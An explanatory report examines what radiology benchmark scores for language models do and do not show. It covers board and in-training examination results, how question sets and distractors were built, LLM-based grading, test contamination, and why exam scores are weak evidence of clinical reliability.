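# Reliability of language models for decision support in radiology: what benchmark accuracy does and does not establish

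## What do language models do in radiology, and what does a benchmark score report?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound. Radiologists report their findings in writing, so the specialty took an early interest in language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions or draft text. Researchers usually test these models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and publish the accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference. On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the models now do as well as radiologists in training. People cite such scores as evidence that the models are fit for decision support, meaning software output that a clinician may consider when making a decision but that does not determine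 the decision alone. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what a model would do in a hospital and what the score measures.

### One scan through the department

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman becomes short of breath ten days after a knee replacement. Her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs and requests a CT scan. In its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, the American College of Radiology asks that requests give the relevant signs and symptoms, and adds that a specific question helps. Many requests don't meet this standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) describe radiologists piecing together the clinical context from scattered notes.

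At this stage, software can already match the request to guidelines on which scan suits which complaint. One evaluation that El Rai and colleagues cite tested the College's own language-processing tool. The tool's top three suggestions included the right guideline for 98% of simple queries, compared with 86% of indications taken from real practice.

Somebody then has to choose the protocol: the type of scan, the part of the body, whether to inject contrast medium and when to start scanning. *Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models* reports that this takes about 6.2% of a radiologist's shift for MRI. Each hospital adapts its protocols to its own machines, time slots and surgeons, so an answer that is right in one hospital can be wrong in another. In *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Bahaaeldin, Nowak and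 colleagues (2026) gave five models 100 request forms and scored their answers on the type of scan, the region, the contrast phase and the urgency. They also counted the forms on which a model got all four right. If a model is right 90% of the time on each item and its errors are independent, it gets all four right on only 66% of forms (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The radiologist then reads the scan, looking for the clot, comparing the images with earlier ones and considering the patient's history. Suppose she finds no clot but notices an unexpected 2 cm nodule on the left adrenal gland. A language model could suggest what the nodule might be, based on either her description or the images.

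Her report has three main parts, which *Chatbots in Radiology* lists as the indication (why the patient had the scan), the findings (what the radiologist observed) and the impression (what it probably means). A model may draft the impression from the findings, draft the whole report, or check a finished one for errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies of such systems. It treated these tasks separately because a system that writes a report from an image can fail in ways that a system editing a doctor's text cannot.

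The impression may also recommend follow-up, here a second CT without contrast medium to characterize the nodule, and somebody has to check that the second scan takes place. *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model on judging whether a later report counted as the follow-up recommended in an earlier one. The researchers had to tell GPT-4o that a scan still counts if it covers only some of the recommended findings, which is a rule of local practice that the model could not have derived from medical knowledge.

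If the scan had shown something that needed immediate treatment, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist would have phoned. The American College of Radiology recommends reporting such findings by phone or in person and recording who was told and when.

Questions also come up during radiology work, such as whether contrast medium is safe for a patient with weak kidneys. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* tests models on 100 synthetic consultations of this kind.

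All of these steps involve language, as *Best Practices for Large Language Models in Radiology* (2025) stresses. But El Rai and colleagues found that the research concentrates on image analysis and reporting, with much less on ordering and follow-up. Most multiple-choice benchmarks cover an even narrower task, in which someone describes a case and the model picks the diagnosis.

### Text-only, image-taking and retrieval-based systems

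A text-only model can comment on an adrenal nodule only after a person has seen the nodule, measured it and typed a description. Its benchmark score measures how well it works from such descriptions. The score doesn't measure the ability to find and measure abnormalities on a scan, which is much of the difficulty of radiology.

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. The company Harrison.ai describes one in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The software uses the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's history and earlier reports to draft a report, which a radiologist edits and approves. The product is still investigational, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared it.

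A retrieval-based system looks up passages from a reference source and gives them to the model with the question. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, which later appeared as *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*. In the conventional version, a model extracts up to five keywords from the question, and the software fetches matching articles from Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online radiology reference. The software splits the articles into overlapping chunks of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds to the prompt the three chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's vector.

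In the multi-step version, a coordinating program runs a separate research module for each answer option. Each module searches for evidence and rewords its query if the results are poor. The program then compiles the evidence for and against every option into a short report, which the model under test reads before choosing an answer. This design requires a list of options, which a patient's case does not provide. Wind and colleagues intend the system for open-ended questions in practice, where something else would have to propose the candidate answers first.

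Retrieval can also supply examples instead of facts. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a bank of 11,399 past reports on CT scans of the lung arteries. For each new set of findings, they gave the model the three, five or ten most similar reports to imitate, so that it would write impressions in the department's own style. "Retrieval-based" therefore covers products with different purposes, and developers can add retrieval to both text-only models and models that also accept images.

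American regulation treats text and images differently. Under the FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyzes a medical image for a diagnostic purpose is a medical device subject to the agency's oversight. To avoid being classed as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria: it analyzes no images or signals, works with medical information, supports a health professional's decision, and lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software.

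A text-only model can fall outside FDA regulation. One of the agency's examples is a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, said the FDA would previously have regulated this program and that the new position "opens the door for many LLM use cases." Tools that help referring doctors choose a scan also stay outside FDA regulation, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). A hospital may therefore be offered a text-only product that no regulator has examined, and the developer's benchmark score may be the main evidence available.

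### From question to score

Here is an invented question of the usual type, built on the same patient after her second scan.

> A 61-year-old woman has an incidental 2 cm nodule in the left adrenal gland. On CT without contrast medium the nodule is uniform and measures 4 Hounsfield units. What is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Metastasis
> B. Lipid-rich adenoma
> C. Pheochromocytoma
> D. Adrenal hemorrhage

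The description and the question form the stem. The reference answer is B, and the three wrong options are distractors. Hounsfield units measure density on a CT scan, with water at zero. A uniform nodule below about 10 units contains a lot of fat, which suggests a benign adenoma.

Researchers put each question to a model inside a prompt. Wind and colleagues told each model that it was a knowledgeable medical expert and instructed it to select the most appropriate option from A to D. The prompt gave no worked examples or reference material, so this was a zero-shot test. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero and collected one response per question. A second model, Mistral Large, then compared each response with the reference answer and replied only "Yes" or "No" to whether the response contained it. The researchers checked a sample of these verdicts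 by hand and found no disagreement. Each "Yes" earned one point and each "No" earned none, so a model with 78 points on the 104 questions would have an accuracy of 75%.

The procedure is cheap and easy to repeat, which is its main advantage, but the final percentage does not show how guesses, double answers and "I don't know" replies were scored. Blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average. When a model named two options, which was rare, Wind and colleagues gave the point if the right one was clearly among them. Their zero-shot prompt offered no way to decline. Their conventional retrieval prompt let a model reply that it did not know, but under the scoring rule that reply earns zero, the same as a wrong diagnosis. The American College of Radiology, by contrast, asks radiologists who cannot answer the clinical question to state why.

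Each error also lowers the score by one point, whatever its consequences for the patient. Calling this adenoma a metastasis would frighten the patient and might lead to a needless biopsy, while calling a metastasis an adenoma could leave a cancer untreated.

The question stem describes a case in which most of the work is already done. Somebody has noticed the nodule on a scan meant for the lungs, ordered the right second scan, and measured the density in the right place. Wind and colleagues say they used multiple choice solely as a benchmarking tool, and they list the static, text-only format among their study's limitations. Carey (2025) reports in *Practical advice for taking AI forward* that Woojin Kim, a physician who gave a keynote at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, told his audience he was "not a fan" of testing language models this way.

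Studies of diagnostic tests use measures other than plain accuracy, because accuracy misleads when a condition is rare. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Prevalence is the share of all tested patients who have the condition.

If 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, a prevalence of 2%, a program that always answers "no collapsed lung" has an accuracy of 98% and a sensitivity of zero. A better program, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, finds 18 of the 20 but also raises 98 false alarms, so about five in six of its alarms are false. In a trauma unit where 30% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, only about one in five of the same program's alarms would be false. El Rai and colleagues describe this problem in software that moves urgent scans up the reading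 list, which can produce too many false positives where a disease is rare if it was trained where the disease is common. A multiple-choice benchmark has no counterpart to prevalence, since every question has a right answer among its options and the question writers choose the mix of diseases.

### What "reliable" would mean in use

A radiologist deciding whether to rely on a model first needs it to be correct on her own department's cases. Those cases reflect local protocols, scanners and disease mix, and come with requests of uneven quality. El Rai and colleagues caution that accuracy on curated data does not necessarily carry over to such settings. A benchmark score can show that a model gets many textbook associations right, and a model that failed such a benchmark would be a poor candidate. The department still has to measure how far that accuracy carries over to its own cases.

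The model should also give the same diagnosis if the radiologist enters the adrenal case twice or rewords it slightly without changing the relevant facts. Wind and colleagues set the temperature to zero and took one response, which makes the comparison between models cleaner but shows little about this consistency. A hospital's product may run at a different temperature. The model behind a product name may also vary. Wind and colleagues note that GPT-5 routes queries to different underlying models, and they treat it as a system with no fixed architecture.

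Every system will make some errors, so it matters whether people catch them. Huang and colleagues separate omission errors, in which a report misses a clinically relevant finding, from commission errors, in which it contains an unsupported one. A radiologist can check an invented finding against the image. An omission is probably harder to catch, because nothing in the draft prompts her to look. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, makes both kinds of error harder to catch, as does fluent prose. Some studies score drafts by their textual similarity to a radiologist's report, but as Huang and colleagues point out, similarity does not show whether a draft missed a critical lesion. For example, a draft could omit the one sentence about an adrenal nodule from a long report on the lungs and still be nearly identical to it.

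Finally, the system has to be safe when an input is missing. Some requests arrive without a history, and some earlier scans are in another hospital's archive. The American College of Radiology warns that informal opinions carry inherent risk, partly because doctors often give them without earlier studies or an adequate history. A model that answers only from an incomplete prompt carries a similar risk. Exam-style questions rarely test for this, since they normally include everything the answer requires. For the woman with the nodule, a CT scan from five years ago might be missing, and a safe draft would state that nobody had compared it with the current images.

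## How well do models score on radiology examinations?

Recent results for OpenAI's GPT-6 models come from broad medical and visual tests rather than radiology examinations. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.79 on the image questions of MedXpertQA, a set of difficult questions from many medical specialties. It scored 0.97 at naming the level of a vertebra and 0.96 at naming the view in a mammogram, but only 0.73 at identifying the findings on a chest X-ray. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra accurately located the pancreas on an abdominal CT scan, but it did much worse than specialized software on two-dimensional medical images.

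Examination scores can take more than a year to be published. *Enhancing medical education with AI* (Bakhsh and Ageely, 2026) appeared in November 2026, fourteen months after the models were tested. Most published scores describe models about a year old, so current models probably do better. Newer models don't always score higher, however. On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 200 cases, the 2025 model Gemini 3 Pro had higher raw accuracy than the newer Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

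### Two Japanese board examinations

Japanese radiologists take one examination after a three-year residency and another, in diagnostic radiology, after at least five years of training. The English names differ by one word, so scores on the two exams are easy to confuse.

Toyama, Harigai and colleagues (2023), in *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Bard on the official board examination*, tested three chatbots on 103 questions from the earlier-career examination. They left out one question with an image and one with a table because the chatbots could not handle them. GPT-4 answered 65.0% correctly, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) 40.8% and Google's Bard 38.8%. GPT-4 did better on questions that needed only recall and basic understanding (79.7%) than on those that needed application or analysis (45.5%). No radiologists answered the questions for comparison. The real pass mark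 is secret, so Toyama and colleagues used 65% as a stand-in, which GPT-4 just reached. In the real examination that year, 232 of 247 candidates passed.

Nearly every question in the diagnostic examination comes with images. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 233 of the examination's image questions in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each scored 70%. This study had no human group either.

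Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, added the 2025 exam questions, which brought the set to 327. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 76.8%, GPT-5.1 74.6% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9%. For the 94 questions from 2025, they also had answers from five radiologists who had just passed the exam. The radiologists averaged 72%, with scores between 65% and 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on the same questions.

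That comparison is the best evidence so far of a model outscoring qualified radiologists on a board examination, but it is weaker than it sounds. The five radiologists reproduced their answers three months after the examination, using memory and any notes they had kept, and reworked the questions whose answers they had forgotten. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists may have forgotten some answers or learned more in the meantime, and that five people are a small sample. But all five had passed, so a score higher than the best of theirs would very probably have been a pass too.

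Miki and colleagues also ran the 94 questions five times. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer in all five runs on 80 of them. Using its majority answer for each question lowered its score from 88% to 85%, still slightly above the best radiologist's.

The models earned some of their points for correct answers with poor reasoning. One question showed an ovarian cyst in a pregnant woman, with a nodule in its wall that looked like cancer but wasn't. All four models chose the right diagnosis, while two of the five radiologists got it wrong. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 placed the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Across the 2025 questions, two radiologists gave low ratings to the image descriptions in 109 of the models' responses. The most common fault, in 47 of them, was describing a lesion that did not exist.

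### The American in-training examination

The American College of Radiology runs an in-training examination, which residents take to track what they have learned. *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination* (Young, Paloka and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 106 of the exam's public questions. OpenAI's o1 scored highest at 71.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 69.8% and o3 at 68.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34.9%. When the researchers marked the reasoning as well as the answer, o1's score fell to 60.4%.

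*Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, 2026) used what appear to be the same 106 questions. Five of the seven models answered all of them. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the five at 76.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest at 65.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenEvidence, answered only the 42 questions without images and scored 88.1% and 83.3%. If the questions are the same, the best score on the full set rose by only five correct answers between the two studies, from 76 to 81.

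Huang, Samvelian and colleagues compared the models with resident scores from a 2024 paper by Payne and colleagues and did not test residents themselves. Residents in their second year after medical school had scored 52.8%, and those in their third had scored 61.9%. All five models scored higher than both groups. In the United States, the second year after medical school is usually the first year of radiology training, so these residents were near-beginners, and their scores don't indicate how a practicing radiologist would do.

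### Eighteen residents, and the same questions a week later

In *Large language models in radiology exams*, Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026) tested models and 18 residents on 100 questions without images, 20 in each of five subspecialties, drawn from a textbook and a question bank. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90 right in English and 89 in Turkish. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 86, ChatGPT-5 85 and Grok-4 84. The residents answered in Turkish. The eight third-year residents averaged 75.8%, the three second-year residents 66% and the seven first-year residents 58.7%. Atlanoğlu and Gedik conclude that the models' knowledge is comparable with that of senior residents, though "senior" here means third-year.

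A week later, three of the models, but not Gemini, answered the same 100 questions again. Their totals barely changed, with ChatGPT-5 going from 85 to 89, Grok-4 from 84 to 82 and Claude from 86 to 87.

Individual answers changed more than the totals did. Atlanoğlu and Gedik report agreement between the two sessions as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. ChatGPT-5's kappa was 0.559. Together with its two totals, this implies that it switched between right and wrong on ten questions, improving on seven and worsening on three. Grok-4 switched on twelve, improving on five and worsening on seven, and Claude switched on only three. These are minimum counts of changed answers, because kappa here doesn't capture a switch from one wrong option to another.

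A doctor who asked Grok-4 the same question in both weeks would therefore have had about a one in eight chance of getting one right and one wrong answer, even though the model's overall accuracy changed by two points. Atlanoğlu and Gedik interpret the kappas as a sign that newer models are becoming more stable, which seems fair for Claude but generous for the other two.

### Text questions and image questions

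The studies that included both kinds of question all found lower scores on the ones with images.

| Study | Questions without images | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Bakhsh and Ageely, average of seven models | 95.2% of 60 | 64.5% of 60 |
| Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, range of five models | 88.1–95.2% of 42 | 46.9–64.1% of 64 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, range of five models | 85.0–98.0% of 100 | 63.6–85.9% of 198 |

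Bakhsh and Ageely's questions were the easiest of these by design, since two radiologists wrote them to match a course for fourth-year medical students. The models still missed more than a third of the image questions. No students took the test, so nobody knows how they would have scored.

The gap is consistent, but the two columns contain different questions, so it may not be due only to the difficulty of reading images. Bakhsh and Ageely also submitted the text questions in batches of ten and the image questions one at a time, which they list as a limitation.

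Liu and colleagues also had two radiologists check what each model had written about the 198 images. Every model named the type of scan and the part of the body correctly at least 99% of the time. Finding the abnormality was harder, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, identified it in 88.4% of the images. GPT-6 Luna Decisions showed a similar pattern a few months later, with near-perfect scores for vertebra level and mammogram view and a much lower score for chest X-ray findings.

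A model can also answer some image questions without using the image. In Bakhsh and Ageely's test, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 40 of the 60 image questions right, as many as ChatGPT-4o. Huang, Samvelian and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3.1's successor, V3.2, as a text-only model. If V3.1 could not interpret images either, it got two-thirds of the image questions right from the text alone, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on the Japanese questions when the researchers withheld the images.

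### A developer's mock of the British fellowship examination

The tests discussed so far are all multiple choice, but in the current short-case part of the British fellowship examination, candidates write down what they see. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of this part by Harrison.ai, which makes the model being tested. The real papers are not public, so the company assembled 16 mock papers of 25 abnormal X-rays each. A language model marked each answer out of five, for a maximum of 125 per paper, and the pass mark averaged 73.2.

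The best version of Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 10 of the 16 papers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none, but these results are poor evidence of what those models can do. The company ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and cut Claude's answers off at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words to describe a case.

Mall and colleagues also tested Harrison.Rad 1.5 on an older exam format, which the Royal College of Radiologists retired in 2025. About half of the X-rays in this format are normal, so candidates must also recognize when nothing is wrong. The best version of the model passed 24.3% of 70 mock papers, while between 40% and 59% of human candidates passed the real exam at their first attempt. The version that had done best on the short cases did worse on this format, which Mall and colleagues attribute to its tendency to describe X-rays in detail even when they were normal.

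The same report suggests that a model can be good at picking a diagnosis from a list and bad at producing one. On 13,390 multiple-choice diagnosis questions, most models scored similarly. Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 82.0%, GPT-5.4 77.6% and MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, 79.3%. On the short cases, where models had to describe the findings in their own words, GPT-5.4 averaged 44.6 marks out of 125 and MedGemma only 21.7. MedGemma was allowed 500 tokens, so a tight word limit cannot explain its result. The two tests used different cases and marking, and an independent team should repeat the comparison.

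### Why the percentages do not make a league table

Ranking models by their scores on different question sets can put them in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on Atlanoğlu and Gedik's questions, which are text from a textbook and a question bank. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 85.3% on the Japanese diagnostic examination, which consists of board questions with images. Gemini 3 Pro's score is lower because the questions differ. When Miki and colleagues tested both models on the same 327 questions, it scored 14 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

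Scores vary widely even when only image questions are compared. Gemini 3 Pro got 64.1% of the image questions in the American in-training examination and 85.9% of those in Liu and colleagues' set. Because the model is nominally the same, most of this 22-point difference must come from the questions and how researchers asked them. Oddly, the model did better on the Japanese examination for candidates with five years of training than on the American one for residents.

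A model's score depends partly on the test's format and answer key. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and 20% on those with five. It scores only 10% on the Japanese questions that require two correct choices out of five, since there are ten possible pairs. Huang, Samvelian and colleagues had the official answer key. The Japanese answers are unpublished, so Miki and colleagues decided on the answers themselves and dropped questions on which their radiologists could not agree. That probably removed some of the most ambiguous questions, although they dropped only two of 96 for 2025.

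The effect of language on scores is harder to judge. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 got 89.9% of the English questions right and 68.1% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese questions came from national qualification examinations for senior staff, while most of the English ones came from a medical journal's image quiz and a reference website. When Atlanoğlu and Gedik gave ChatGPT-5 the same 100 questions in both English and Turkish, it got 84 right in English and 85 in Turkish. The gap in Liu and colleagues' study may therefore be due more to the source of the questions than to their language, though the Turkish results may not hold for Chinese.

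Scores also go out of date. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was published in November 2026, but its abstract still sums up language models with two GPT-4 scores, 80.6% on board-style examinations and 47.8% on image-based reasoning.

Comparisons over time are safer when researchers keep the examination the same. On the 233 Japanese questions, Hirano and colleagues measured 42% for an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on the enlarged set of 327, which suggests that the added questions did not make the test much easier. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85% on the enlarged set. The best score doubled across models released within about two years, which is strong evidence of rapid improvement.

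Scores on the written questions also suggest that current models recall a great deal of radiology across its subspecialties. In Atlanoğlu and Gedik's test, every model scored at least 70% in each of the five subspecialties. Such questions now leave little room for better models to score higher. Gemini 3 Pro missed only two of the 42 written questions in the American examination and two of the 100 in Liu and colleagues' set.

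## Where do the test questions come from, and what do they leave out?

The meaning of a high score on written questions depends on who wrote the questions, what sources they used and how they marked the answers. Three linked question sets can be examined this way because the researchers describe each step and have published much of the material. One set has 80 questions drawn from published teaching cases, another has 24 that radiologists wrote from scratch, and the third has 65 from the Technical University of Munich. Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on all 169 questions in 2025. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues then tested 34 models on the same questions in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026).

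### Eighty published cases

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) runs an online collection of peer-reviewed cases with images, captions, a clinical history and a diagnosis. For *RadioRAG*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) turned 80 of these cases into questions, favoring recent ones, with sources dating from 2020 to June 2023. Each question combines the patient's history with the caption's description of the images. The researchers removed the images because they were studying text-only models, and any list of possible diagnoses (a differential) because it would have narrowed the answer.

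Question 53, for example, comes from a case published in April 2020 titled "Cardiac myxoma", a benign heart tumor. The question describes a patient with systemic symptoms and a mass in the left atrium, next to the wall between the two atria. That position is a textbook clue to a myxoma. Somebody had to find the mass on the scan and work out its position before anyone could write the question.

Captions are also usually written by people who already know the diagnosis and tend to describe the features that support it. One caption that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reproduce gives the size of a thigh mass, its position relative to the muscles and its internal structure, and adds that the bone surface is unbroken, which is evidence against invasion. A radiologist reading the scan for the first time has to decide which of many visible features to mention, but a caption already contains that selection,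 even when the differential has been removed.

Some questions include information that becomes available only after the scan. Question 37 describes a six-year-old boy with a large liver mass and gives his biopsy results, including the shape of the cells and their reaction to a stain. The reference answer is undifferentiated embryonal sarcoma, a rare cancer. In practice, doctors use the radiologist's reading to help decide whether to do a biopsy. A model that answers this question correctly has interpreted a pathology report at least as much as an ultrasound scan.

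Wind and colleagues write that the set covers 18 subspecialties with at least five questions in each. That would take 90 questions without overlap, but the set has only 80, and one question can count under several headings. In the table that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give, the 18 counts add up to 218, an average of 2.7 headings per question. One case of gallbladder cancer counts under seven. Some of the headings, such as CT, MRI and ultrasound, are imaging techniques, not subspecialties. The smallest group, emergency radiology, has six questions, so the minimum of five holds, but the set covers less than the description suggests. A model's scores in two "subspecialties" may depend partly on the same questions.

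At least one reference answer looks doubtful. Question 59 describes a 15-year-old boy with scoliosis, frequent nosebleeds and a lung nodule found on X-rays of his spine. The reference answer is a pulmonary varix, a widened vein, but the source case is titled "Pulmonary arteriovenous malformation", an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein. The nosebleeds fit the malformation better, because one inherited disorder causes both. GPT-4 and Llama3-70B each named that disorder when answering without reference material. Their replies look wrong when compared with the reference answer, even though they nearly match the title of the case.

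### Twenty-four new questions

Models might have seen the RSNA cases during training, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues added 24 questions of their own. A radiologist with five years of experience wrote them, and another with 14 years checked them.

These questions are mostly shorter. Some test a single fact, such as which chemotherapy drug doctors use most often in a certain procedure for liver cancer. One resembles the adrenal example from the start of this report. It describes an adrenal lesion that loses signal on a particular MRI sequence, and the answer is an adenoma. Others ask for a list, such as the possible causes of cavities in the lung.

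The subject labels contain mistakes here too. A knee fracture appears under gastrointestinal imaging and a bile duct disease under musculoskeletal imaging, probably because someone swapped the labels of two neighboring questions. These mistakes don't affect overall accuracy, but they do affect the counts by subspecialty.

### Where the wrong answers came from

In the original study, models wrote their own answers and two researchers graded them. Wind and colleagues converted all 104 questions to multiple choice. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to draft three wrong options for each question. A board-certified radiologist reviewed these options, and the team revised or discarded any that were trivial, implausible or misleading.

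For the heart tumor, the distractors were a papillary fibroelastoma, a rhabdomyosarcoma and a blood clot in the left atrium. This way of producing distractors takes little effort, and it worked well here because all three are real possibilities for a mass in the heart, so a model can't eliminate them on common sense alone.

The instructions to the drafting models suggested "synonyms, closely related concepts, or common misconceptions" as distractors, but a synonym of the right answer is also right. The first question passed the radiologist's review even though two of its options can be right. It describes a 66-year-old woman with a breast lump whose mammogram shows a round mass that contains fat and has a calcified rim. Three of the options are categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, and the fourth is an oil cyst, a harmless pocket of fat left by damaged tissue. The reference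 answer is presumably "BI-RADS 2", meaning benign, because that option repeats the title of the source case. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the oil cyst. But an oil cyst is benign and belongs in category 2, and it is the only option that is a diagnosis.

The researchers who wrote the 80 questions had removed the differentials to avoid helping the models. The conversion also partly undid this precaution, because the four answer options form a short differential that always contains the right diagnosis. The change is larger for questions that ask for a list, because recognizing a complete list of causes is much easier than producing one.

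o3 wrote the wrong answers and was also one of the 25 models tested. A model may find it easier to reject wrong answers it wrote itself. Wind and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that the radiologist's review and the fixed reference answers keep it small. They may be right. o3 got the highest score of any model without reference material, but it was also a strong model, and only a rerun with wrong answers from another source could show whether writing them helped its score.

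### Sixty-five questions from Munich

Wind and colleagues describe the Munich set in their abstract as "65 real-world radiology board examination questions", but they say in their methods section that two radiologists developed the questions from representative cases and key concepts in the German training curriculum at the university. Farajiamiri and colleagues call the questions "board-style", which fits the methods better.

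When candidates sit a real examination, the examiners learn how many of them get each question right, and they can drop a question that the best candidates keep missing. They also set a pass mark. If the Munich questions never appeared in an examination, they have no record of candidates' answers and no pass mark, so a model that gets 80% of them right has not passed a German board examination. The only human result that Wind and colleagues report for these questions comes from one radiologist.

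Each Munich question has five options instead of four. The researchers say they formatted these questions like the 24 written by radiologists, which suggests that GPT-4o and o3 drafted the wrong options for the Munich questions too. Random guessing would score about 23% across all 169 questions.

### How a reply earned a point

Mistral Large judged the replies and was also one of the models tested. Its scope for favoritism was limited because it only had to check whether the reference answer appeared in a reply "fully or as a clear part of the explanation".

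The judge's instructions are loosely worded. Given reference material, GPT-3.5-turbo answered the breast question by discussing all four options and then choosing the oil cyst. Its reply therefore contained the presumed reference answer, with reasons in its favor, even though the model chose a different option. Under a literal reading of the instructions, the judge should have given that reply a point. The hand check of a sample found no disagreement with the judge, so Mistral Large may not have applied the instructions literally.

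Giving the point to replies that named two options, one of them correct, was also lenient. Guessing two of the four options at random on every question would average 50% instead of 25%. Such replies were rare here, but a hospital that reuses the method with a wordier model should check how often they occur.

Farajiamiri and colleagues added a rule that treats the last option a model states as its choice. They applied it only to replies already marked incorrect, to identify which wrong option the model had picked. A model therefore kept any point it had gained by naming several options.

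*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), recommends that researchers validate any model they use to extract answers. The hand check was good practice by that standard, but it would have been simpler to have each model end its answer with a single letter and compare the letters.

### What happens when the questions are public

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or the cases behind them, in a model's training data. It can allow the model to answer from memory instead of working out the diagnosis, even if the question is worded differently. If the training data include a page titled "Cardiac myxoma", with its history and captions, they contain nearly everything in question 53, along with the answer.

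The RSNA cases could have been in the training data for most of the models. The last of the cases appeared in June 2023, and Wind and colleagues list a later training cutoff for 23 of their 25 models. A late cutoff doesn't prove that the cases were included, but Farajiamiri and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out overlap for any family of models.

The original study contains a rough test for contamination. Without reference material, five of the six models scored between 7 and 11 points lower on the 24 new questions than on the 80 public ones, while a radiologist scored about the same on both. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the gap is only two or three questions out of 24, and the new questions are of a different kind. On the Munich questions, which were unpublished, models on average scored higher than on the other 104, the opposite of what contamination would produce.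 A radiologist also scored higher on them, which suggests that they were easier. Contamination may have raised some scores, but these comparisons can't show by how much.

A private question set loses its protection once somebody publishes it. By June 2025 the *RadioRAG* paper included all 24 of its new questions with their answers. Wind and colleagues ran their tests that July and August, and list a July 2025 cutoff for three of the models. They then released the Munich questions with their paper. In 2026 Farajiamiri and colleagues described all 169 questions as publicly available, but repeated the original assurance that the Munich questions were absent from online case collections and known training data. That assurance applied to models trained before the release, and for a model trained afterward, the Munich set may be no safer than the RSNA cases.

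However, outsiders can find problems such as the doubtful answer to question 59, or the breast question with two defensible answers, only if researchers publish the questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish some questions for inspection and keep the rest private for testing new models.

### Why the same score means less for a model

No residency program relies on an in-training examination alone. By the time a resident takes it, senior radiologists have checked her reports on real patients and know whether she overlooks small findings and whether she asks for help when she should. The exam result adds to what her supervisors already know.

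In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that medical licensing examinations test the baseline knowledge a doctor needs before practicing, and so act as a proxy for readiness. Examiners have refined them over decades by observing how people perform. There is no such record for a language model with the same score, and Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that the examinations work as a proxy for models too.

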